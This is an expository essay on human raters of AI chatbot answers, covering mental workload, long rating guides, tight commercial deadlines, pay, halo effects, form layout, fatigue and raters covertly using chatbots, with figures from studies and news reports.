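Two raters can both spend five minutes on an item while one finds it easy and the other struggles to keep the rules in mind. The second rater has a higher mental workload, which is psychologists' term for how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up.

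The best-known questionnaire for it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of these six and pick the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a factor becomes its weight, w, and the overall score is a weighted average of the ratings, r:

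workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose a rater with a long guide and a short deadline gives these answers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 80 | 4 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The weighted score is 66. Many researchers leave out the weights and take a plain average, which would be 51 here, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

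The separate NASA-TLX ratings may be more useful to a developer than the total. High time pressure suggests that raters need more time, while high mental demand suggests that the task or the guide is too complicated. Rashkin and colleagues recorded completion times, which can't distinguish between these causes. The survey in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* covered difficulty, fatigue and confidence, which overlap with parts of NASA-TLX but don't give a comparable workload score.

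A long guide can be demanding partly because people can keep only a little information in mind while they use it. This capacity is called working memory. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven simple items, such as digits. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people can't rehearse the items or group them together.

A rater who compares two answers has to remember what the user asked for, what each answer claims and which rule applies. Apple's special definition of a truthful summary is one more thing to remember. With practice, a rater may remember several such rules as a single familiar pattern, which takes up less memory.

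A form can have more than four categories without overloading working memory, because raters can judge one category at a time and the form shows them which one comes next. Working memory becomes a problem when they have to combine information that is not on the screen, such as an exception on page 40 and a priority rule on page 120.

### Guides too detailed to remember

In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), Elangovan, Liu and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs treat an unmanageable guide as a design fault. Their framework has six parts: consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that can distinguish between models, user experience, responsible AI and scalability. They argue that researchers should design human evaluation as carefully as companies design software, because the rater is the user of the guide and the form.

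They borrow five tests from usability research, all of which can apply to a rating guide:

- **Easy to learn:** how quickly new raters can do basic tasks, and how much they remember after a break
- **Efficient:** how quickly experienced raters finish an item
- **Effective:** how completely and accurately they do the work
- **Error tolerant:** how many mistakes they make, how serious these are and how easily raters can recover from them
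- **Engaging:** how much raters like using the guide and the form

According to Elangovan and colleagues, a guide that is too detailed to remember does badly on the tests of learning, efficiency and errors. Raters who have forgotten a rule must look it up, which slows them down, or work from memory, which makes them less consistent and is likely to lower agreement.

Leaving out details can also cause disagreement. The same paper lists ambiguous instructions, missing boundary cases and too few examples among the causes of inconsistent ratings. One of its examples, taken from work by Pradhan and others, is the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters may want to know whether a toy dog, a wolf or a partly visible dog counts. Pradhan and others suggest that raters first look for ambiguous cases, and that the designers add some of these to the instructions with the correct labels before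 the main work starts. This should make the guide clearer, but it also makes it longer.

Elangovan and colleagues do not say at what length a guide becomes too detailed. They wrote a position paper and did not test a short guide against a long one with raters judging the same items. Some of the studies they cite support the broader view that usability affects label quality. By their account, Wu and Quinn found that simple words and a logical order can improve instructions, while Alagarai Sampath and others found that a better interface can make raters more accurate. These findings concern how instructions are written and displayed, both of which could be improved without removing any rules. The claim that too many rules lower agreement is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

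Asking raters whether they like a guide won't show how much work it takes to use. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu but worked faster and made fewer errors with a single-level one. The InstructGPT raters who called their instructions clear might still have been slow or inaccurate when applying them. To find out, a developer would need to time the raters and test them on items with known answers.

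### Time limits in commercial work

Commercial raters often cannot take as long as they need. The Bloomberg report *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking answers from Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini. The raters worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture. Six of them told Bloomberg that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year.

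Whether three minutes is enough depends on the item. A rater reading 240 words a minute would spend all three minutes reading a 720-word item, with no time left to judge it. But the Hyderabad raters took only 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer once they had enough practice and a source to check it against.

The work also depends on how thoroughly raters must check an answer, and Google's guide did not require much checking. Raters were to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", and when they rated helpfulness, they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guide classed this error as minor. Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, told Bloomberg that even small mistakes like this troubled her, because they could make it harder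 to notice when a correct-looking answer is wrong. Another example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which is much riskier to check with a quick search than the date of a film.

Ed Stackhouse rated Bard's answers as an Appen employee. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), testimony that his union published as a press release, he said that raters often had two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to check for accuracy. He also said that an automated system could lock raters out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks, if they worked too slowly or handed back too many tasks.

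Google had already disputed part of this, telling Bloomberg in July 2023 that AI did not automatically flag raters for exceeding their time targets and that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture declined to comment. Google also said that some raters who worried about accuracy might have been working on tasks about tone or presentation, and that ratings did not directly affect the model's output. This could explain why some deadlines were too short for a proper fact-check, but it is harder to reconcile with the guide's instruction to make sure answers did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information".

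Two years later, raters at GlobalLogic, another of Google's contractors, made similar complaints. One of the ten current and former employees Bansal spoke to said that her limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months, although she still had to read, check and rate responses of around 500 words each. If she had two responses to read, as another rater described, reading would take about four minutes, so the new limit would have cut the time left for checking and rating from about 26 minutes to 11.

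Other raters described different pressures. Rachael Sawyer said she had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said she had less than a week of training, and that her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then questioned her for working too slowly. A third rater said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. She also said that when raters had to meet to resolve disagreements, the more domineering person would bully the other into changing their answer. Such meetings take extra time and can raise agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

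All of this comes from personal accounts, and the raters who speak to journalists may be unhappier than their colleagues. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many combined data points that help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its algorithms or models. Google's statement does not address whether raters have enough time. Combining the ratings would not remove mistakes that most hurried raters share.

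Complaints about time are not limited to Google. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, written by someone who had rated answers for several outside firms, also describes the deadlines as too short. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 American data workers conducted between April and July 2025. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey shows that these complaints extend beyond a few interviews, but its percentages may not hold for raters in general, because the organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and not all of them rated AI answers.

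### Questions outside a rater's expertise

Raters can save time by passing difficult items to somebody else. In December 2024, Google took this option away from GlobalLogic's raters in most cases, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Raters had previously skipped prompts if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

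One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, which may not require knowing the subject. A spokesperson said the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new automated benchmark, as another way to check factual accuracy.

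Google's argument has some merit, because a rater without medical training can tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is badly organised, and if raters skipped every such answer, Google would have less feedback on specialist subjects. But its approach only works if the notes affect how it uses the ratings, for example if it ignores the accuracy rating whenever a rater reports a lack of knowledge. Otherwise, guesses will end up in the data.

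Some raters say they had to do more than the instruction implies. One told Bansal that he was given questions on astrophysics and mathematics and told to check their accuracy, although he had "no knowledge" of either subject. Jackson-Artis said she once had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert. A rater in this position can spend a long time learning about the subject or submit an uncertain judgement, and a deadline of 10 or 15 minutes makes an uncertain judgement more likely.

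### Pay and unpaid time

Reported pay varies widely, even among raters in the United States. Some of the higher figures come from Outlier, a platform the data company Scale AI owns. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes one journalist who rated chatbot answers there, usually in 30-minute blocks, using a rubric and looking up scientific or mathematical facts.

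| Work | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract raters, 2023 | From $14 | Alba |
| Stackhouse's own pay, 2023 | $14.50 | Stackhouse |
| GlobalLogic generalist raters, 2025 | From $16 | Bansal |
| GlobalLogic "super raters", 2025 | From $21 | Bansal |
| Two journalists on Outlier | $17–20 for most projects; about $35 | Nieman Lab |
| US data workers surveyed in 2025 | Median of $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

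Google told Bloomberg that it does not employ these workers and that its suppliers decide their pay, benefits and hours. But the time per item still affects a project's cost. At $16 an hour, a 30-minute rating costs $8 in wages and a 15-minute rating costs $4. If five people rate every item, a 15-minute limit saves $20 per item, so whoever pays for the work has a strong reason to set it.

Hourly rates overstate what raters earn if part of their time is unpaid. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. *Wyden, Colleagues Demand Answers from AI Companies*, a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, claims more broadly that workers spend as much as a third of their time on unpaid work. Nieman Lab also mentions accusations that Outlier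 failed to pay people for hours they had logged. Scale AI's spokesperson commented in that article on why the company recruits journalists, but is not quoted on pay.

None of these figures separates the time raters spend on instructions from other unpaid time. At $15 an hour, the 3.5 hours needed to read a guide as long as Apple's would be worth about $53. If those hours were unpaid, a rater would lose about 27 cents per item after rating 200 items, or $2.66 per item after rating only 20.

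Paying a fixed amount per batch creates a similar problem, because raters who read the guide carefully, look up rules and check facts earn less per hour. Each student in the story study received $100 for 60 pairs. Based on their median times, the fastest earned about $55 an hour and the slowest about $14.

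## Errors that long rating forms produce

Raters who run short of time or attention still have to fill in the whole form. Some let one impression decide several ratings, or check only part of an answer. Others choose the first rating that seems acceptable, or ask a chatbot to do the work. These shortcuts produce label noise, the part of the labels that comes from rater error rather than from the answer. Averaging several raters' scores reduces only the errors that differ from one rater to the next.

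### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one impression of an answer affects a rater's scores in separate categories. In the Denver example, answer A is short and well written but gives the wrong boiling point. A rater annoyed by the error might also mark down its language and concision, and the form would then record three faults where the answer has one. The halo effect makes category ratings correlate more strongly than the answers' actual qualities do.

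Some of the ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are very strongly correlated. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four narrower categories. *HelpSteer2* used the same five scales for answers that mostly came from stronger models. The table shows each category's correlation with helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

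| Category | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two scores. Wang and colleagues calculated that all four categories together account for 73.0%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add only about 0.3 percentage points. Those three ratings may still be useful for controlling a model's style.

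The halo effect could produce a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, but so could a real link between the two qualities. For example, an answer that gives the wrong boiling point is unhelpful because it is wrong. The definitions also overlap, because Wang and colleagues require a correct answer to include all the pertinent facts as well as contain no errors. An answer that omits something the user needs should therefore lose points on both scales.

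*HelpSteer2* attributes the higher correlation (0.94, up from 0.85) to the better models, whose answers were nearly all coherent, so that helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. But Nvidia also changed how it collected the ratings. One rater scored each answer in the first dataset, while at least three raters scored each one in the second, and the researchers dropped items whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Combining several raters' scores and removing disputed items both reduce random error, which tends to raise correlations whether or not there is a halo effect.

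A rough calculation suggests that raters did carry some errors over from one category to the other. After filtering, agreement between raters was 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness. If that figure is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of

(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

If raters' errors on the two scales were independent, the average scores for helpfulness and correctness could not correlate above about 0.92, even if both scales measured the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.94, which suggests that the scales share some errors, but the margin is small and weighted kappa only approximates the reliability needed to calculate the limit. Shared errors also don't always come from a halo effect. A rater who overlooks a false date will reasonably score the answer too high on both scales.

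The low correlation for verbosity doesn't rule out a halo effect. On Nvidia's scale, verbosity describes how much detail an answer contains, so a rater who likes the answer has no obvious reason to raise or lower that score.

Researchers can separate halo from real overlap by changing one quality of an answer and leaving the others alone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using a test they had planned as an attention check. Crowdworkers marked ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some items paired a prompt with an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes the answer irrelevant, but it doesn't make its facts false or make it contradict itself. The instructions also told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request.

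Raters correctly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance and did not penalise them for repetition or formatting, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults. Another possible explanation for the factual errors is that a summary of the wrong article mentions people and events the rater has no source for, so the rater may have guessed that they were false. That would not explain why raters also saw contradictions within the answer, so a halo effect seems the better explanation. All of these raters used the same list of ten error types, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shorter list would have reduced the effect.

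### Confident wording

An answer's tone can mislead raters even if the form never asks about it. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

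The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the main comparison. They report that including the refusals does not significantly change the conclusions.

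Much of the error probably occurs because checking a fact takes longer than noticing tone. Raters agreed well on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance) but less well on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). When other raters gave the same answers a single score from 1 to 5, refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rule that puts truthfulness first, like Apple's, can't prevent this, because raters can apply it only to the errors they find.

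Adding raters would not solve the problem if most of them trust a confident tone. A reward model could then learn to prefer assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, although good answers might sound more assertive anyway. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in ways other than preference training.

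### What raters leave out

Raters also cope with a demanding form by attending to only part of what it asks about. The best experiments on this come from medical education, where examiners often score a trainee on several categories at once.

In *Selecting and Simplifying* (2016), Tavares, Ginsburg and Eva had experienced examiners watch three videos of paramedics treating a simulated patient. Half of the examiners scored seven categories, including communication and decision making. The other half scored only two of the seven, history taking and procedural skill, so the researchers could compare both groups on those two. The examiners also named each relevant action they noticed.

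| Result | Two categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant actions noticed, history taking | 38.6% | 24.0% |
| Relevant actions noticed, procedural skill | 36.2% | 23.5% |
| Reliability of the average of ten raters | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Examiners with seven categories noticed over a third fewer of the actions relevant to the two categories that both groups of examiners used. Their scores were also less reliable, meaning that differences between the paramedics accounted for a smaller share of the variation in scores.

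A single rater's scores were less reliable than the average of ten raters' scores. *The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour* (Tavares, 2014), the doctoral thesis that describes the study in full, gives somewhat different reliability figures. It puts the reliability of a single score at 0.11 with two categories and 0.07 with seven. The shorter form helped, but one examiner's score was not dependable with either form.

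An earlier experiment in the thesis used students from paramedic programmes as raters and found a larger difference. A single score had a reliability of 0.70 when students rated two categories and 0.45 when they rated seven. Students who scored two categories gave the best performance significantly higher marks than the middling one, while those who scored seven did not.

Tavares and his colleagues also interviewed the 43 examiners who had scored seven categories in the later study. Some said they had concentrated on the categories they considered most important, but they disagreed about which ones those were. Others picked out whatever was easiest to see, or looked only for mistakes. Two examiners could therefore score the same category after watching for different things. This kind of simplification would be recognisable in the data as low agreement between raters whose individual scores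 all seem reasonable.

Even when raters simplify, experts can think about more than one or two qualities. In *Workplace-based assessment* (2013), 34 supervisors of general practitioners thought aloud while rating trainees, and they used a wider range of categories than earlier research had suggested. They also differed substantially in the standards they applied, so some variation between raters may have little to do with the length of the form.

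The reason ratings improve with fewer categories is also uncertain. Paravattil and Wilby (2019), in *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, reviewed six studies. Three found better ratings when examiners judged fewer categories at a time, but none of the studies that measured mental workload found an objective reduction in it. Examiners in the later Tavares study did report that seven categories took more effort. The measures may be too crude to detect the difference, or the longer form may have made examiners think about a performance differently than they normally do.

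The number of items on a form isn't enough to predict how well raters will do. Paravattil and Wilby describe an experiment by Hurley and others in which examiners used a checklist of either 20 or 40 yes-or-no items. The longer checklist did not reduce accuracy or agreement. Raters know exactly what to look for when an item is as specific as "asked about allergies", but they have to decide for themselves what counts under a category such as "situation awareness". By the same reasoning, OpenAI's eleven yes-or-no labels for InstructGPT might have been easier to apply than Apple's six categories, though no experiment has compared the two forms.

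The thesis also provides indirect evidence on whether longer forms increase halo. It reports the share of score variation that came from a rater's own view of a particular performance, applied across the two categories that both forms shared. Among the students, this share was 25% with seven categories and 9% with two. Among the experienced examiners, it was 32% and 29%. More halo would raise the share, but so would honest differences in what raters noticed. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only three videos.

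The effect is probably smaller for raters who have plenty of time to judge AI answers. The examiners could not pause or rewind the videos, and they had to speak while they watched, whereas a person judging a chatbot can reread the answer for each category. A rater with a deadline of a few minutes works under conditions closer to the examiners'.

In HelpSteer2, raters' initial agreement was higher for helpfulness and correctness (a kappa of about 0.47 for both) than for verbosity (0.34), complexity (0.29) and coherence (0.17). Raters may have concentrated on the first two categories and given less thought to the other three. But most answers were coherent, which can lower kappa by itself, and people may disagree about what makes an answer complex.

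### Satisficing and the cost of saying yes

A rater who is satisficing picks an acceptable option without weighing the others, just to finish the form. Survey researchers use the term, which comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In rating data, satisficing might show up as long runs of the same score, very short completion times or heavy use of the middle of the scale. Each of these also has innocent explanations. For example, a rater may give a run of 5s because the answers were all good.

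Some forms reward false ratings as well as careless ones. Suppose a form asks for the false sentence, the correct fact and a source whenever a rater marks an answer as untruthful. A rater who flags the boiling point in answer A must fill in three more boxes, while one who marks the answer as truthful moves straight on. After a few items, raters learn which rating saves time. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites several survey experiments in which people gave incorrect answers to shorten a questionnaire. If raters do the same, they will report fewer faults as they get to know the form, even though the AI's answers have not improved.

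This evidence comes from surveys, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in AI rating. Raters have less reason to hide their opinions than people answering personal questions, but they may repeat the same form hundreds of times. HelpSteer3's raters have to justify every comparison, so choosing a particular side doesn't save them any writing.

Kern and colleagues tested how the layout of a form affects the labels. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a form for marking whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people rating each tweet. All participants saw the same definitions and examples and could return to them at any time.

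| Version of the form | Tweets rated offensive | Tweets rated hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

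The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Satisficing would predict this, since a rater who has ticked one box can move on without seriously considering the other, while separate screens require an answer to each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that most real projects use a single screen because it needs fewer clicks.

An earlier experiment complicates this explanation. As Kern and colleagues summarise it, raters in Beck and others (2022) found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both labels were on one screen. With separate screens, the figure was 35.4% when the hate speech question came first and 33.8% when it came second. In Kern's experiment, the single screen instead produced fewer offensive labels. A developer could not have predicted the direction of the effect from a general rule about lazy raters.

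Question order affected hate speech labels more consistently. In Beck's experiment, raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The difference in Kern's two-screen versions was much smaller, 29.6% against 28.2%, but went in the same direction. Raters who have just called a tweet offensive may feel that they have already registered their objection. On a form for AI answers, a rater who has marked an answer Not Truthful might similarly be less inclined to call it harmful.

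These experiments show that a developer comparing two models should use the same form for both. If raters judged one model's answers on a one-screen form and the other's on a two-screen form, the form alone could make one model seem more offensive. The experiments can't show which layout was most accurate, because tweets have no official label for hate speech.

Kern and colleagues then trained separate models on the labels from each version. They used BERT, an older language model that researchers often train to classify text, and repeated the training ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that raters had flagged and its accuracy on tweets they had not, so guessing would score 50%.

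On test labels from all five versions combined, models trained on the single-screen labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. Four-fifths of those test labels came from the other versions, which could have put the single-screen models at a disadvantage. But these models also did worst on test labels from the single-screen version itself, so the single-screen labels were probably noisier and not just stricter about what counts as offensive. For hate speech, the differences between versions were again small, and models scored highest when tested on the single-screen labels. The form affected what the models learned, but no version was best for everything.

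A short form does not guarantee careful work, even from raters with good records. For *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to score short explanations on only two qualities, informativeness and clarity. The workers had completed at least 5,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, yet their agreement was only 0.139. Seven graduate students, who received training and had to pass a test, reached 0.721. The groups differed in several ways, including who did the rating and how they prepared, so the comparison doesn't show which differences mattered.

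### Fatigue and drift

Fatigue lowers the quality of a rater's work over a session. Drift is a gradual change in the standard the rater applies, and it can happen even when the rater isn't tired. A rater who has seen thirty poor answers may begin to give a 5 to work that would have earned a 3 at the start. Fatigue mostly adds random errors, which partly cancel out across raters, but drift shifts scores in one direction. It can therefore distort a comparison between two models if all the raters see one model's answers early and the other's late.

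Researchers often plan for rater fatigue without measuring it. To limit fatigue, Wang and colleagues divided 80 prompts among groups of volunteers so that nobody ranked answers to more than 20. *HelpSteer2* reduced the answers per prompt from four to two to lighten raters' cognitive load. Hosking and colleagues also showed raters two answers at a time because they expected five to be too demanding. These precautions are sensible, but none of the projects tested them against the heavier workload.

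The five-version experiment comes closer to a measurement. Some raters judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then judged the same tweets for offensive language, while others did the rounds in the opposite order. Models did worse at predicting the offensive-language labels when those came from the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the later labels, but they found no similar effect for hate speech and did not measure how tired the raters were.

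The shares in the table also have more than one possible explanation. Raters flagged offensive language in 59.0% of tweets in the first round and 54.4% in the second, and hate speech in 33.5% and then 31.8%. Tired raters might have overlooked some cases, raters might have become used to the tweets and stopped reacting to them (drift), or the first question might have changed how they understood the second.

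Other evidence is just as indirect. The students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* worked at a steady pace, but that doesn't rule out fatigue. The changed choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would count as drift only if they tended to shift in the same direction.

A proper test of rater fatigue would place items with known answers at random points in a session and compare accuracy at the beginning and end. A developer would need about 200 such items from each half of the session, pooled across raters, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Repeating a few identical items early and late would also help reveal drift, as long as raters did not recognise them. Rater fatigue is plausible, but these studies do not show after how many items or hours quality falls.

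### Unauthorised use of AI

Some raters give the work to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media on 22 September that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. He spoke to three contractors from various OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had been dismissed for using AI. One contractor said that colleagues used it "all the time". Cox also obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

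Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for AI training. Mercor told him that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

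The article does not show that long guides or heavy workloads caused the cheating. One dismissed contractor told Cox that they "just needed a little boost" and took no joy in the work, which could mean fatigue, boredom or a wish to finish sooner. Cox does not compare projects that have long guides with projects that have short ones. Nobody knows how many raters use AI without being caught.

Other contractors review the work of OpenAI's contractors, looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and unusual speed. These reviewers must judge the overall pattern and may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Most of these signs appear only when the rater has written something. If a rater only clicks on the better answer, speed may be the only clue, and an experienced rater can also be fast.

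Checks on agreement may not catch these raters either. When Huang, Kwak and colleagues had ChatGPT score the same explanations three times, its scores agreed at 0.743, slightly more than those of their trained students. Several raters who secretly consult the same chatbot could therefore agree as well as careful people do. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, and filtering at various stages discarded about half of all annotations collected. Filtering out raters who disagree could keep the chatbot users and drop an honest rater who noticed something the others had missed.

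The problem predates OpenAI's current projects. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and others, which found that workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform used ChatGPT to write annotations and that the people paying for the work had difficulty detecting this. The time saved makes it tempting, since ChatGPT took 3.5 seconds per item in the explanation study and the students took 120.

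A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about avoiding the work in a different way, by either choosing at random without paying attention or picking the worst answer on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but it can make a large difference to the result for a single item. If three raters vote on which of two answers is better, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This falls to 80% if one of the three votes at random, and to 64% if one always picks the worse answer.

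## Do more detailed instructions give better labels?

Even a careful rater can give a bad label when the question is unclear. Developers usually try to fix this by adding a definition, a rule or an example to the guide.

Adding detail is meant to remove ambiguity, and many people who do similar work want more of it. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed employees of five data-labeling companies. The 298 respondents whose answers passed a reliability filter named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating and poor input data.

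Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, list "Detailed Guidelines Help" as one of seven myths about human labels. They concede that more precise guides eliminate disagreement, but deny that they improve the labels. In their view, raters end up making choices they don't believe in, and nobody can see afterwards which items were ambiguous.

Their examples come mostly from a project in which crowdworkers decided what medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence explaining that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. This disagreement is useful because it suggests that the sentence is a poor example of either relation. A rule for such cases might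 have made everyone choose "treats", and a model would then have learned from both sentences as if they were equally clear.

A rule can also lead raters to agree on a strange label. Aroyo and Welty describe a 2002 guide, developed over more than a year, that told raters to assume geographic relations never change. Under this rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" is labeled as placing her in the capital, even though on one clear reading she has just left it.

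These examples show that a detailed rule can do harm, but not how often. Aroyo and Welty don't compare a detailed guide with a simple one on the same items. Their alternative also needs many raters. In their experiments, the spread of labels became stable only with about 15 workers per sentence. HelpSteer3 had three to five raters per item, and with so few, a two-to-one split could come from an ambiguous answer or from one rater in a hurry.

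### One rule or a range of opinion

Part of this dispute disappears once a developer decides what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labeling. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply the one view set out in the guide, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guide or that the guide is inadequate. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own views, and disagreement may be what the developer wants to learn about.

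Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters and corrects for chance agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
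| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition's place taken by detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines made a very large difference. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first two groups, so those raters did only slightly better than chance.

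The raters given the short definition were supposed to apply a criterion, but they agreed with each other no more than the raters who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A developer who asks raters to apply a rule but barely explains it may therefore collect their opinions without realising it.

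Whether a guide for rating AI answers should set a rule or leave the judgment to raters depends on the category. Water has one correct boiling point in Denver, so a developer gains nothing from differing opinions about it. A company also needs one rule if it wants a model to follow its policy on harmful content. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, and mention a 300-page guide for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. But people can reasonably differ on whether a reply to someone whose cat has died is warm enough, and a rule that settled the matter would hide this disagreement from the developer.

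Collecting opinions properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative range of opinions on each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters from the population of interest. One study they cite collected labels from 641 people for only 15 texts.

Apple and OpenAI mix the two approaches by letting raters use their own preference when the rules don't settle the choice. That may be sensible for choosing an answer, but it makes disagreement hard to interpret. If one rater prefers the kind answer and another prefers the list of symptoms, the recorded choices don't show whether one of them broke a rule or their tastes differ.

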